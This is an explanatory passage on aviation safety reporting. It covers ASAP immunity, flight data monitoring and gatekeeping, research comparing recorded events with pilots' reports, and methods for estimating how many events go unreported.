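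How well a report protects a pilot depends largely on whether it is the only evidence of the event. Suppose a captain climbs 400 feet above the assigned altitude and nobody else reports it. The captain's report is then "sole source". The committee cannot reject it for being late, and neither the company nor the FAA can use it to punish the captain, unless it involves crime, drugs, alcohol or falsehood. If a controller has also reported the climb, the FAA, like a European authority, may use the controller's evidence to investigate, but not the captain's account. The company may likewise discipline the captain based on what it learned independently.

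The main argument for these programmes is that they produce sole-source reports, which describe events the FAA has no other evidence of. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs ASAPs for private and business operators, received 760 reports on 432 events between January and June 2026, and 703 of the reports (about 92%) were sole source (ACSF, 2026). This figure does not measure how many events went unreported, and it comes from business aviation, so the share at large airlines may be different.

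A falling count can also mislead. ACSF's monthly count of reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. AIN (2025) reported that ACSF suggested seasonal effects, better safety or lower participation as explanations. AIN thought lower participation was more likely because other reporting channels remained busy. ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the lower volume an encouraging sign of effective safety work, but said the foundation would watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

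ACSF supported the encouraging reading by noting that all five of the most frequent types of event had declined, but this is weak support. People tired of filling in forms would report less of everything, whereas a fix for altitude errors should reduce those errors more than mechanical faults. A better sign is that reports of events the FAA also knew about from other sources fell from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to fewer than 30 in each of the latest four quarters. Pilots would have reason to report those events even if they were tired of forms. In its 2026 review, ACSF concluded that its data could not yet quantify how much the actual risk had changed.

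Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. In 2023 the FAA renewed the rule that shields ASAP information from public records requests, arguing in its *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information As Protected* that companies would otherwise probably stop sharing it. Even the DOT's auditors could not get the airlines' ASAP records in 2009.

### Does immunity protect careless pilots?

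Those auditors were investigating the death of a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, on 16 January 2006. He was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran up the engine. The pilots reported the accident to their airline's ASAP within 24 hours, and the committee accepted the report. An FAA inspector who believed that the pilots had intentionally disregarded safety complained to the auditors. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA's member of the committee had once flown for the same airline and had passed the inspector's confidential complaint to the airline and the union.

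The pilots received warning letters. FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty against the airline, and the NTSB listed the airline's poor training of contract mechanics as a contributing factor. Other mechanics involved in the accident had also asked for protection, but a committee refused them.

The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from ASAP, as NASA's system does. They reasoned that the programme exists to uncover events that would otherwise stay hidden, and investigators already examine accidents. The FAA replied that staff might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview with investigators. The auditors rejected this, saying that professionals understand their duty to be candid with a federal investigator.

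The FAA had the better argument on candour. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* makes the same point about crews who survive accidents, saying that the consequences of admitting an error often obstruct the investigation. But the auditors were right that waiving penalties in exchange for reports is less worthwhile after an accident, when wreckage, recorders and witnesses already supply much of the evidence. The FAA's 2020 rules define reckless and intentional conduct, which the auditors had also asked for, but still do not list accidents among their exclusions.

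The auditors also found that some participants saw ASAP as an amnesty. In FAA surveys, 50% of respondents reported this perception in 2005, 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007. The 2006 survey had only 12 participants, so 16% was two people, and the changes from year to year mean little.

Many pilots thought the programme was too harsh. Pilots at Delta, American, US Airways and Comair withdrew after disputes over what their airlines could do to people who reported. Some regarded extra training or a check flight as punishment. Delta's pilots stayed out from December 2006 until January 2009. Their withdrawal is direct evidence that pilots' willingness to report depends on protection from punishment, though the auditors did not measure what Delta failed to learn in those two years.

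When a pilot's report is the FAA's only source, granting immunity gives up almost no chance to discipline anyone, because the FAA would have had no case without the report. NASA's waiver gives up more, because it spares pilots whom the FAA has already caught and could otherwise have fined or suspended. The FAA accepts this to encourage reports from everyone else, but it excludes deliberate acts and anyone with a recent violation on record.

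Carelessness, however, does not disqualify a pilot from the NASA waiver. A careless pilot whom nobody else notices could report the same mistake to NASA ten times, and NASA could not tell that one person had written all ten reports. ASAP reports are signed, so an ASAP manager can see the repetition, and the committee can refuse protection to a pilot who keeps making a mistake that earlier training was meant to correct.

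## How does recorded flight data reveal events that crews did not report?

Flight data monitoring (FDM), unlike mandatory, confidential and company reports, does not depend on somebody noticing an event and choosing to write it down. An airline copies the data that its aircraft record on ordinary flights, and software searches the copies for readings outside limits the airline has set. The search finds an approach that was too steep whether the crew didn't realise it or realised it and didn't report it.

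British Airways and Scandinavian Airlines had each used recorded flight data this way for more than 20 years when the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) explained how American airlines could set up a programme. Flight Operational Quality Assurance, or FOQA, is the American name for the practice.

### From the aircraft to the safety office

Sensors on an airliner measure its speed, height, pitch, bank, engine power and the position of its flaps and landing gear, usually once a second. A unit collects the readings and sends them to the crash-protected recorder that investigators recover after an accident. It also sends them, often with additional data, to a quick access recorder, which need not survive a crash but lets staff retrieve the data easily. By 2004 some quick access recorders could store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement.

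Maintenance staff can swap the recorder's memory card every 3 to 20 days and send it to the safety office, while newer recorders transmit the data wirelessly once the aircraft has parked. At the office, software converts the raw data into feet, knots and degrees, using a map of where the recorder stores each measurement. If an engineer changes the recording format and nobody updates the map, the software will produce wrong values.

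Next, the software compares the values with a set of event definitions and flags an exceedance when a value, or a combination of values, passes a preset limit. Some definitions need only one signal. For example, the recorder logs every resolution advisory from the collision-avoidance system, so the airline can find the advisory whether or not the captain reported it. Others combine several. The FAA suggests detecting a go-around, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away, by looking for near-maximum engine speed and a climb of more than 300 feet that starts below 2,000 feet.

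An analyst checks that the event is real, and a team of pilots and airline staff decides what to do about it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013) gives the example of a hard landing. The analyst confirms the reading and compares it with earlier hard landings. Engineers inspect the aircraft and find no damage. Operations staff assess the flying, talk to the crew and revise the pilots' briefing for that airfield. The analyst then tracks whether hard landings continue at that airfield and on that runway.

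This last step also has to cover related measurements, because a fix can move a risk elsewhere. If an airline changes its procedures to slow the descent into one airport, it should check that crews there have not started landing too fast or too far along the runway.

### One event, second by second

An aircraft following the usual three-degree path to the runway at 140 knots over the ground descends at about 740 feet a minute. The FAA gives 1,000 feet a minute as an example of an upper limit on approach. Its suggested definition of an excessive descent rate also includes a range of heights and a minimum duration, and each airline fills in the numbers.

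Suppose an airline monitors the descent rate between 1,000 and 50 feet above the runway. It flags a level 1 event if the rate exceeds 1,000 feet a minute for at least three samples in a row, and a level 2 event if it exceeds 1,300 for at least three in a row. The table shows the descent rate, in feet a minute, during eight seconds of each of four approaches.

| Second | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C | Flight D |
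|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 880 | 940 | 960 | 890 |
| 2 | 960 | 1,060 | 1,180 | 900 |
| 3 | 1,040 | 1,120 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 1,070 | 1,170 | 1,410 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 990 | 1,130 | 1,350 | 2,400 |
| 6 | 930 | 1,040 | 1,210 | 2,400 |
| 7 | 900 | 970 | 1,080 | 910 |
| 8 | 870 | 920 | 950 | 900 |
| Software's result | No event | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |

The software ignores Flight A because it exceeded 1,000 feet a minute for only two seconds, perhaps in a gust. Flight B stayed above that rate for five seconds, and Flight C stayed above 1,300 feet a minute for three seconds.

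The analyst rejects the event on Flight D, although it looks the worst. At the recorded 2,400 feet a minute, the aircraft would have descended 160 feet in four seconds. The radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, shows a descent of about 60 feet, which matches the 900 feet a minute recorded just before and after. The repeated value of exactly 2,400 also suggests a fault, because real descent rates vary from second to second. The airline marks the event as invalid, keeps it on file to help improve the program, and asks engineers to check the equipment.

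Faults can also hide events. The UK Civil Aviation Authority describes systems that smooth out rapid changes in the vertical acceleration data before recording them. A hard landing appears as a brief spike in vertical acceleration, so the software would never find one on such an aircraft.

A correct reading can trigger an event even when nothing went wrong. At an airport where the approach path is 4.5 degrees, an aircraft at 140 knots has to descend at about 1,115 feet a minute, so every well-flown approach would trigger level 1. It is better to set a separate limit for that airport, as the UK Civil Aviation Authority recommends, than to delete the event and miss steep descents everywhere else. The authority adds that if a standard procedure keeps triggering an event, the airline should consider whether the procedure itself is safe.

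### Moving the limit

Airlines choose the limits, and each choice trades missed events against false alarms. In this invented example, an experienced captain has examined all 10,000 of an airline's approaches and judged that 200 were too steep. The table shows how three possible limits would have performed.

| Limit (feet a minute) | Approaches flagged | Too steep and flagged | False alarms | Too steep but missed |
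|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,150 | 190 | 960 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 160 | 240 | 40 |
| 1,200 | 110 | 90 | 20 | 110 |

The lowest limit finds 95% of the steep approaches, but five out of six alarms are false. At ten minutes for each review, an analyst would spend about 190 hours on them. The highest limit requires 18 hours of review but misses more than half of the steep approaches. The minimum duration involves the same trade-off. If the airline in the previous example required one sample instead of three, it would flag flight A. If it required six, it would no longer flag flight B and would downgrade flight C to level 1.

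Severity levels reduce the conflict because an airline can treat minor and serious events differently. In an FAA example, an airline might count every bank of 45 degrees or more to follow the trend, but investigate in detail or contact the crew only when the angle reaches 60 degrees.

In practice an airline rarely knows how many events it has missed, because nobody examines the approaches that the software passed. It sees only the number flagged, which depends on how an event is defined. If the invented airline lowered its limit from 1,000 to 900 feet a minute, its count would nearly triple even if its crews flew exactly as before. An airline therefore has to record each change of definition and its date, or it may mistake the resulting jump in the count for a trend in the flying.

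### Measurements from every flight

Exceedances cover only the flights that broke a limit. Most airlines now also store routine measurements, which are the same few values from every flight, such as the highest descent rate below 1,000 feet, the speed over the runway threshold, or the distance from the threshold to the touchdown point. These values show what normal flying looks like and can reveal a change before many flights break a limit.

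Suppose an airline makes 200 landings a month at one airport. The highest descent rate on each approach averages 800 feet a minute and follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 80. About 0.6% of approaches, or roughly one a month, exceed 1,000 feet a minute. Air traffic control then changes the arrival route, and the average rises to 830. The airline should now expect three to four such approaches a month. But even at the old rate, about one month in eight would have three or more, so one month's count would be weak evidence of a change.

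The average is much more informative. With 200 landings, the monthly average would usually stay within about 11 feet a minute of 800 if nothing had changed, so a rise of 30 would be clear after one month. The airline could raise the matter with air traffic control at that point, even though only a handful of approaches would have exceeded the limit.

Routine measurements detect small shifts that affect many flights, but exceedances are better for catching one dangerous approach among 200, because a single approach barely moves an average.

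### What airlines have found

The FAA says that combined data from many flights have proved more useful than detailed data from one flight for finding the causes of recurring problems. If every aircraft type descends too fast into one airport, the cause is probably the airport's procedures or its air traffic control. If only one type does so, the airline should look at that aircraft or its pilots' training.

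Unstable approaches are the best-documented example. According to the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information as Protected* (2003), counts of these approaches by airport and runway showed where airlines needed better checklists and training, and where air traffic control and published approach procedures needed to change. Airlines and the FAA then changed procedures. The FAA says this information was previously unavailable, which implies that pilots' reports had not supplied it. But the FAA was making a case for protecting the data, and it did not name the airports or say how much the approaches improved.

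Several British airlines have also learned from flight data that their crews found visual approaches harder than the instrument approaches they had practised in the simulator. Another airline reviewed its go-arounds and found one in which the crew had raised the landing gear more than 30 seconds after moving the flaps. It added go-arounds to its next simulator sessions, which showed crews how easily they could forget the gear if the pilot who was not flying missed the call of "positive climb". The UK Civil Aviation Authority, which describes the case, does not say whether the crew had reported the delay, but a busy crew could easily fail to notice such a slip.

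The same authority also describes an operator that missed a pattern in its own data. After a Boeing 767 landed hard at Bristol, investigators found that the operator's past data showed an unusually high rate of hard landings on runway 09. The operator had not noticed because it had analysed hard landings by airport rather than by runway. It had also never set a rate above which it would act.

A hard-landing rate calculated for a whole airport can hide a problem on one runway. In a hypothetical example, an airline makes 2,000 landings at an airport, 1,600 on one runway and 400 on the other, with eight hard landings on each. The airport's rate is 0.8%, close to the airline's network average of 0.7%. But the rate is 0.5% on the busier runway and 2% on the other, nearly three times the network average.

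### Who can find out which crew it was

Pilots would have good reason to resist a system that records every flight and reports their mistakes to management. Airlines therefore usually hide crew names at the start and let only one person, the gatekeeper, link a flight to its crew. The gatekeeper is typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' association, and nobody may follow up an event with an individual pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees.

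When the team needs to know more about an event, the gatekeeper contacts the crew. The FAA's model plan for airlines gives the safety office seven working days after the data arrive to check whether an event is valid. The airline then permanently removes everything that identifies the crew, so nobody can ask them about the flight again. The plan also includes a company promise never to discipline a pilot based on the data.

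If staff collect a memory card after 20 days and the office uses all seven working days, the gatekeeper may be asking about an approach from a month earlier, and few pilots will remember the details. Wireless transfer avoids much of this delay.

The software sometimes finds an event that the crew was legally required to report but did not. The UK Civil Aviation Authority advises airlines to encourage the crew, through the confidential contact, to send a report without prejudice. The crew then gets the protection that comes with reporting, and the airline gets an account of what happened. After a very hard landing, engineers cannot wait for a report because the aircraft may be damaged. They need to know immediately which aircraft it was, but not who flew it.

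The gatekeeper can also address repeated mistakes by the same pilot, which NASA's anonymous reports cannot reveal. One British operator uses the Poisson distribution to identify pilots who have had an unusually high number of events in six months. A union representative, the only person involved who can match the coded number to a pilot, then talks to the pilot. Any extra training is recorded in the monitoring programme's file, not in the pilot's training record.

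A test that flags pilots with seven or more events in six months will pick out some who were just unlucky. If pilots average two events in that time and all fly equally well, each has about a 0.45% chance of reaching seven. In an airline with 1,000 pilots, four or five would reach it by luck alone, so a confidential conversation is a more sensible first response than a penalty.

The promise of confidentiality has exceptions. The UK Civil Aviation Authority says it would be irresponsible to guarantee total confidentiality when safety remains at serious risk, or to overlook gross negligence. It advises airlines to agree in advance on a group, usually including pilots' representatives, that decides such cases. It says airlines very rarely need this procedure.

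### Voluntary in America, compulsory elsewhere

American airlines do not have to monitor their flight data. An airline that does can ask the FAA to approve its programme. If the FAA approves, it promises not to use the data to penalise the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must give the FAA combined data with identities removed, usually at quarterly meetings, and correct any dangerous trend it finds. If the airline fails to act, the FAA can withdraw its approval, which ends the protection.

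According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, a 2026 request to continue collecting the information, 57 operators have a FOQA programme and four more are waiting for approval. The FAA estimates that each operator spends about 30 hours a year preparing the data. The main American pilots' union wrote in support of the programme. The number of operators is a poor measure of how much flying the programme covers, because a few large airlines make most of the flights.

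Since 1 January 2005, standards set by ICAO, the UN aviation agency, have required airlines to monitor flight data from aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 27,000 kilograms. ICAO also recommends monitoring for those above 20,000 kilograms. Programmes must not be punitive and must protect the people who are the source of the data. European and British law adopted the 27,000-kilogram limit. A Boeing 737 is well above that limit, but the ATR 72, a common regional propeller aircraft, weighs about 23,000 kilograms, so ICAO only recommends monitoring it. Australia also requires monitoring for certain aircraft.

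A legal requirement covers airlines that would never volunteer, which may have the most problems to find. But it cannot make an airline look carefully at the data it collects, as the hard landings at Bristol showed. The American scheme gives airlines a reason to act on their findings, because they could lose their protection if they don't, but an airline that wants to avoid scrutiny can stay out.

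Coverage is incomplete under either system, because cards fail and some aircraft may lack equipment. European airlines that want to base pilot training on their own data must first collect data from at least 60% of the relevant flights, and from at least 80% to extend the programme. These minimums apply only to training, but they show that regulators do not assume every flight will be in the database.

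### When courts or police want the data

The American protections restrict the government. The FAA may not use the data for ordinary penalties, and under a separate order, the data it receives from an approved programme is exempt from public records requests. The FAA can still release information to support a case over a criminal or deliberate act. Neither rule settles whether a court could order an airline to hand over data it holds.

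Elsewhere the exceptions for legal proceedings are explicit. *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025), from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority, lists who may receive data that identify a person. The list includes analysts, the pilot who liaises with crews, and anyone the law requires or authorises to receive the data. That would include a police officer or court with the necessary legal power.

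An airline can limit what a court could obtain by removing pilots' names and other identifying details from its flight data early, but it is not allowed to do this once an investigation needs the data. In Britain, after an accident or an occurrence that must be reported, the airline has to keep the data identifiable until investigators have finished with them or confirmed that they do not need them. Pilots therefore have the least confidentiality in the serious events that are most likely to reach a court.

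These limits affect whether airlines take part. Before the 2003 order, American airlines with approved programmes did not let any data leave their premises, even in combined form. The FAA acknowledged that even after the order, airlines feared a leak from within the agency, and it expected that it would have to earn their trust gradually.

### Does monitoring make flying safer?

The airlines that ran monitoring programmes before 2004 agreed that the programmes had prevented serious incidents and accidents, but they were assessing their own programmes. The FAA concedes that putting a value on an unknown number of prevented accidents is almost impossible.

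A fall in risky events is easier to measure, but it can mislead. Suppose the rate of unstable approaches in a monitoring programme for corporate jets falls from 12% to 6% in three years. The comparison cannot show how much of that fall monitoring caused, since training, aircraft and public attention to unstable approaches could all have changed in that time.

The overall rate of unstable approaches can also fall because a programme's membership changes. If the original operators stayed at 12%, and new members with a rate of 3% came to make two-thirds of the flights, the overall rate would fall to 6% although no pilot flew any better. Such a large shift would be surprising, but a smaller one could explain part of the drop. To rule this out, an analyst would have to follow the same operators throughout, using the same definition of an unstable approach.

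One British operator gives pilots a summary of their flights and events before each regular simulator session, so that they can ask for practice on their weak points. Even if pilots fly better after seeing their own recorded data, the feedback might not be the cause. They may fly more carefully just because they know somebody is studying their approaches.

An airline could test the effect of monitoring on unstable approaches more rigorously by introducing feedback at half of its bases, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest before extending it to all of them. Even a real fall in unstable approaches would not prove that monitoring prevents crashes, because crashes are too rare for a single programme to measure its effect on them.

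### What the recordings leave out

Flight data show what the aircraft did but seldom why. For example, the FAA suggests an event definition for go-arounds ordered by air traffic control, which counts any go-around where the approach was stable and triggered no other event. But the data would look the same if the crew saw a vehicle on the runway and decided for themselves to go around. To find out what happened, the airline has to ask the crew or find their report.

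To detect an event, the software also needs a recorded measurement that shows it. Airliners sound a warning if a crew applies take-off power with the aircraft set up wrongly, for example with the wrong setting of the trim, which helps control pitch. The FAA notes that some aircraft do not record the trim setting. On those aircraft, the software can detect this mistake only if the warning itself is recorded.

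Finally, the software can flag an event only if someone has thought to look for it. Even with a recorder on the United flight of October 1974, ordinary limits on speed and descent rate might have flagged nothing, because the crew could have descended smoothly to the wrong height. To catch the error, the airline would have needed a rule that compared the aircraft's height with the minimum for its position. If a pilot reports an event that the software should have flagged but did not, the report can reveal a missing rule.

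### Searching without preset events

Analysts have long looked for flights that stand out in a graph of a single measurement, such as touchdown distance. Since about 2010, researchers, including groups at NASA and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have developed methods that find unusual flights by comparing many measurements at once, without a list of events to look for.

In a typical method, software takes, say, 60 measurements at each of 90 moments before touchdown, which turns every approach into a list of 5,400 numbers. It then calculates how much the lists differ from each other and groups similar approaches together. The software flags any flight that is far from every group as an anomaly for a pilot to review.

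An approach might be eight knots fast, with the engines near idle and the flaps extended a little late. Each value is within its limit, so the exceedance software flags nothing. But few other flights combine all three, so the approach stands out. The combination could mean that the crew was struggling to slow down, which an airline would want to know.

With these methods, people still have to choose which measurements to include, how to compare them and how unusual a flight must be before someone reviews it. Unusual flights are often safe, for example when an aircraft uses a rarely used runway or lands in a strong wind, so these methods also produce false alarms. And a dangerous practice that most crews share will look normal. If nearly everyone descends too steeply into one airport, the method is more likely to flag the few crews who do not, so an airline also needs fixed limits.

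## How many events go unreported, and how can anyone tell?

An airline that has both flight recordings and crew reports can check one against the other. When software flags an event in the recordings, an analyst looks for a report from that flight's crew. The share of flagged events that have a report shows how often crews report events of that kind.

Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite of Cranfield University in England made this comparison in *Accidents* for a major European airline, using 123,140 flights between June 2019 and May 2021. The software flagged 3,702 events, about three per hundred flights. Crews filed a safety report on 398 of them, or 10.8%.

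### Which recorded events crews report

The airline sorted the events by the kind of accident they could lead to, and the share that crews reported varied widely.

| Possible accident | Events flagged in the recordings | Events with a crew report | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running off the runway | 2,327 | 101 | 4.3% |
| Loss of control in flight | 895 | 149 | 16.6% |
| Flying into terrain under control | 307 | 55 | 17.9% |
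| Mid-air collision | 173 | 93 | 53.8% |
| All | 3,702 | 398 | 10.8% |

Runway events make up 63% of the total and pull the overall figure down. Crews reported about 22% of all the other events.

The mid-air group mixes resolution advisories, which the airline's crews had to report, with altitude deviations, which they could choose to report. Before the pandemic, the group had 128 events, of which 49%, or about 63, were advisories. Crews filed 71 reports. If they reported every advisory, they reported only about 8 of the 65 altitude deviations, or 12%. Nichanian and colleagues do not split the reports by event type, so the real figure for altitude deviations could be higher.

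They suggest that pilots recognise threats from outside, such as another aircraft, more readily than their own errors, such as descending too fast on the final approach. They also cite earlier research in which pilots were more likely to report events caused by weather, procedures or equipment than their own mistakes. But a resolution advisory also sounds an alarm, and the crew must report it, while a fast descent may set off no alarm. The airline's figures cannot separate the effects of the alarm, the duty to report and the wish to avoid blame.

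Crews did not reliably report the worst events either. The airline gives each event a severity score, and crews reported 19.9% of the events that scored 75 or more, leaving 435 unreported. They reported 5.6% of events scoring between 25 and 49 but 13.7% of those scoring below 25, probably because mid-air events tend to have low scores. The airline calculates the score differently for each type of event, so a score of 80 for a landing does not mean the same danger as 80 for a terrain warning.

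The overall figure of 10.8% also depends on what the airline counts as an event. In *What can we learn from severity index on flight data monitoring?* (2023), Li, Nichanian and colleagues counted 4,761 events in what appear to be the same flights. If crews reported none of the additional 1,059 events, the share would fall to 8.4%. An airline with tighter limits would flag more mild events and probably find that crews reported an even smaller share. An event without a safety report may also have reached the airline another way, such as through a phone call to the safety office.

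Matching reports to flagged events can also show whether reports fell because flying became safer or because crews reported a smaller share of events. In the opinion article *Inconvenient truths*, Whittingham, the head of the UK Flight Safety Committee, warned that some regulators and airlines were receiving far fewer reports after the pandemic began, even allowing for the reduction in flying. At the Cranfield researchers' airline, crews reported 10.6% of flagged events before the pandemic, 10.2% in the next period and 12.9% in the last. Crews there do not seem to have become less willing to report, but the same may not be true at other airlines.

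The comparison has a large gap because it includes only events that the software found. A misheard clearance that a crew reported but that left no trace in the data would not be among the 398. The study is therefore good evidence that recorders find many events crews do not report, but it does not show how many reported events the recorders miss.

### Ground warnings near the runway

Equipment makers sometimes hold data that airlines and regulators have never seen. Honeywell makes a terrain warning system that compares an aircraft's position with a stored map and tells the crew to pull up if they are about to hit the ground. Each time the system issues an alert, it saves data from 20 seconds before to 10 seconds after. Honeywell copies the data when an airline returns a unit for repair or an upgrade.

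50 Sky Shades' *Hazardous Airliner Landings Are Rare, Data Show, But Pilot Reporting Lags* (2015), a repost of a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Honeywell found 224 hazardous approaches among nearly 24.4 million flights between 2000 and 2015, or about one in 109,000. In each, the aircraft descended too early on its way to the runway and triggered an automated warning to pull up. None of the 224 crashed, and a Honeywell summary document described the events as "mostly unreported by pilots or [air-traffic] controllers".

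Don Bateman, the Honeywell engineer who led the development of the system, also wrote in *Has EGPWS (TAWS) Helped Lower the Flying Risk for Commercial Transport Aircraft?* (2015) that most alerts so close to the runway go unreported because crews recover very quickly. He added that many pilots hesitate to report such an event unless a controller, a passenger or their airline raises it first. But he did not say what share go unreported or how he knew.

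Honeywell would have had trouble working out that share from its own recordings. Its contracts with airlines keep it from learning the date, time or aircraft registration from the recorded data, according to *Nothing to Reinvent* (Rosenkrans, 2015), a Flight Safety Foundation article. Without those details, nobody can check whether the crew filed a report. Honeywell's engineers help airlines investigate some incidents, so they may have known of cases that never reached a regulator. The engineers' claim is a plausible judgement by people who know the equipment, but weaker evidence than the Cranfield match. Honeywell also sells the system, and a large number of unreported near-accidents helps show its value.

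By late 2014, Honeywell had counted 176 premature descents in about 24 million departures. The later total has 48 more events but only about 400,000 more flights. At the earlier rate, those flights would have added about three events. Honeywell may have widened its definition or found more events in older data, so the two totals do not show that the risk rose.

Terrain warnings are often false, so a count of every alert would exaggerate the danger. FlightGlobal reported that, according to the UK regulator, false warnings outnumbered genuine ones seven to one. This is one reason Honeywell's selected cases are more useful than a raw count.

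In about 80% of the premature descents, the aircraft was descending at close to the normal three-degree angle and at a reasonable rate just before the alert, but toward a point short of the runway. An airline that checked only for steep or fast descents would have missed most of these events. The crews could not have missed the alarm, so any who did not report the event chose not to.

### What radar can count

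Ground radar can also record events without anyone on board having to report them. When an aircraft's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder sends a message that radar can pick up. EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic management in Europe, used a year of these messages to study how pilots responded.

In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) analysed more than nine million flight hours and classed only 38% of advisories as followed, meaning that the aircraft reached the required rate of climb or descent within eight seconds. In 34% of cases the aircraft's vertical speed was in the opposite direction to the one required, in 24% the response was too weak, and in 4% it was excessive. When they allowed 12 seconds, 55% counted as followed.

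These percentages depend heavily on how strictly analysts score a crew's response. After receiving comments, the same analysts removed duplicate encounters, added a second scoring method, and scored 1,176 advisories both ways in *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). Suppose a crew is descending at 1,000 feet a minute when the system tells them to climb. The original method expects them to be climbing at 1,200 feet a minute or more after eight seconds. The second allows five seconds to react, three seconds of moderate acceleration, and a margin for radar error, so it accepts any climb above about 150 feet a minute. The analysts still concluded that crews flew a substantial number of advisories incorrectly.

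The study measured whether crews complied with advisories, not whether they reported them. The same radar data could be used to measure reporting, because European law requires a report of every advisory. An authority could check each advisory in the radar record for a matching occurrence report. EUROCONTROL did not do this in the study.

Michalski and Drozdowski also found that over 14 days, 696 of 122,068 airline flights (0.6%) sent messages showing that the system was in a mode that points out nearby aircraft but gives no instructions to avoid them. They counted only cases above 10,000 feet that lasted at least five minutes. They believe that most of the crews had selected the wrong mode, although some of the messages may have come from faulty equipment. The display still shows nearby traffic in this mode, so a crew can easily overlook the mistake and never report it.

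Events can also go unreported because everyone considers them normal. The French aviation authority studied approaches in which aircraft joined the final path at too sharp an angle, from above, too fast or too late to prepare for landing. It added a function to the controllers' software at Paris Charles de Gaulle that logged these approaches automatically. Over two years the software logged about 4,000 a month, according to Rosenkrans. Most of these approaches probably ended in an ordinary landing, so the figure is not a count of near-accidents.

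André Vernay, who ran the French work, compared it with Amsterdam, where a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed on approach to runway 18R in February 2009. Investigators found that about half of earlier approaches to that runway had also joined the final path late. Vernay said that nobody had complained to the controllers in all those months. He was summarising the Dutch investigation, not a search of every airline's files, but thousands of crews can fly the same risky path without any of them seeing an event worth reporting. Once the Paris controllers saw their own figures, they added marks to their screens showing where to turn aircraft onto the final path.

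### Why pilots do not report

Recordings show which events went unreported, but finding out why requires asking pilots. In 2015 the UK regulator and the British pilots' union paid researchers at the London School of Economics to do this. For *Investigating Reporting Culture Amongst Pilots*, Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock (2015) spoke to 39 pilots, individually or in groups. Most came from the 504 who volunteered after the regulator emailed about 10,000 licence holders. Of the 39, 28 were captains and 13 flew for British Airways, so experienced pilots in secure jobs made up much of the sample.

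All 39 participants believed that some events went unreported, but the researchers did not try to estimate how many. Fear of punishment for an honest mistake was not the main reason. Pilots at the larger airlines, and at most of the others, trusted their employer not to punish a mistake they reported.

Junior pilots worried more about their careers. Some had no permanent contract, and some worked for airlines that did not promote by seniority. They feared that a string of reports, especially about fatigue, would mark them as difficult. Captains knew this, and some said they might hold back a report to protect a junior colleague. The same insecurity could lead to unnecessary reports, because some new first officers were more afraid of getting into trouble for not reporting.

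Many pilots doubted that reporting achieved anything. They filled in a long form at the end of a tiring day and often heard nothing back. Some reported a problem repeatedly, saw no change and gave up. They expected reports to be especially unwelcome when the risk came from the airline's own commercial decisions, such as tight rosters or pressure to carry little fuel.

Other events did not seem reportable. A crew that set the flaps wrongly far from the airport, then noticed and corrected the mistake, might consider the matter closed. Pilots also found it hard to fit fatigue or a breakdown in teamwork into a form designed for technical events. Many considered fatigue one of their greatest risks but had come to accept it as part of the job.

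Pilots who care enough about reporting to volunteer for an interview may report more than other pilots or have more complaints. The interviews can therefore show what kinds of reasons exist, but not how common each one is. The study also came three months before the EU's current reporting law took effect.

Later evidence on job security is anecdotal. Whittingham says that reports at one regional airline fell to about a tenth of their previous level almost overnight when the company began consulting on redundancies. He does not name the airline or give the counts. If he is right, the drop must have come mostly from people reporting less, since safety can hardly have improved tenfold in a few days. When the Honeywell figures came out, the head of the international pilots' federation blamed under-reporting partly on "either punitive or apathetic responses" from airlines and regulators.

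### Estimating what neither channel found

An airline with two lists of the same kind of event can use the overlap between them to estimate how many events are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked.

Suppose an airline's recorders find 200 events in a year, its crews report 60, and 40 events appear on both lists.

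| Invented example | Crew reported it | Crew did not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder found it | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Recorder missed it | 20 | 80 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |
| Total | 60 | 240 (estimated) | 300 (estimated) |

The recorders found 40 of the 60 events that crews reported, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all events, the 200 they found would put the total at 300. The formula is *N* = *a* × *b* ÷ *c*, where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two lists and *c* is the overlap. The airline has seen 220 different events, so an estimated 80 went unrecorded by either channel.

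This reasoning assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that a reported event is no more likely than an unreported one to appear in the recordings. That is rarely true, because a serious event is more likely both to exceed a limit set in the software and to prompt a crew report. The table splits the same totals into serious and minor events, with invented detection rates for each.

| | Serious events | Minor events | All events |
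|---|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Recorder found | 40 (80%) | 160 (40%) | 200 |
| Crew reported | 40 (80%) | 20 (5%) | 60 |
| On both lists | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| On neither list | 2 | 228 | 230 |

The recorders again find 200 events, 60 events are reported, and 40 appear in both sets. The airline again estimates 300 events, but 450 happened. It estimates that both sources missed 80 events, when they actually missed 230. Most of the 60 reports are of serious events, which the recorders are good at finding, so the recorders look better at finding events in general than they are.

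An airline can reduce this error by estimating each group separately. Here the formula gives 40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50 serious events and 160 × 20 ÷ 8 = 400 minor ones, both correct. Estimates from real data would be less exact, because severity also varies within each group and an overlap of eight is small enough for chance to matter.

The usual margin of error for the first calculation runs from about 250 to 350 events, well below the real total of 450. It accounts for chance variation but not for a link between the channels, so the airline cannot detect the problem from it.

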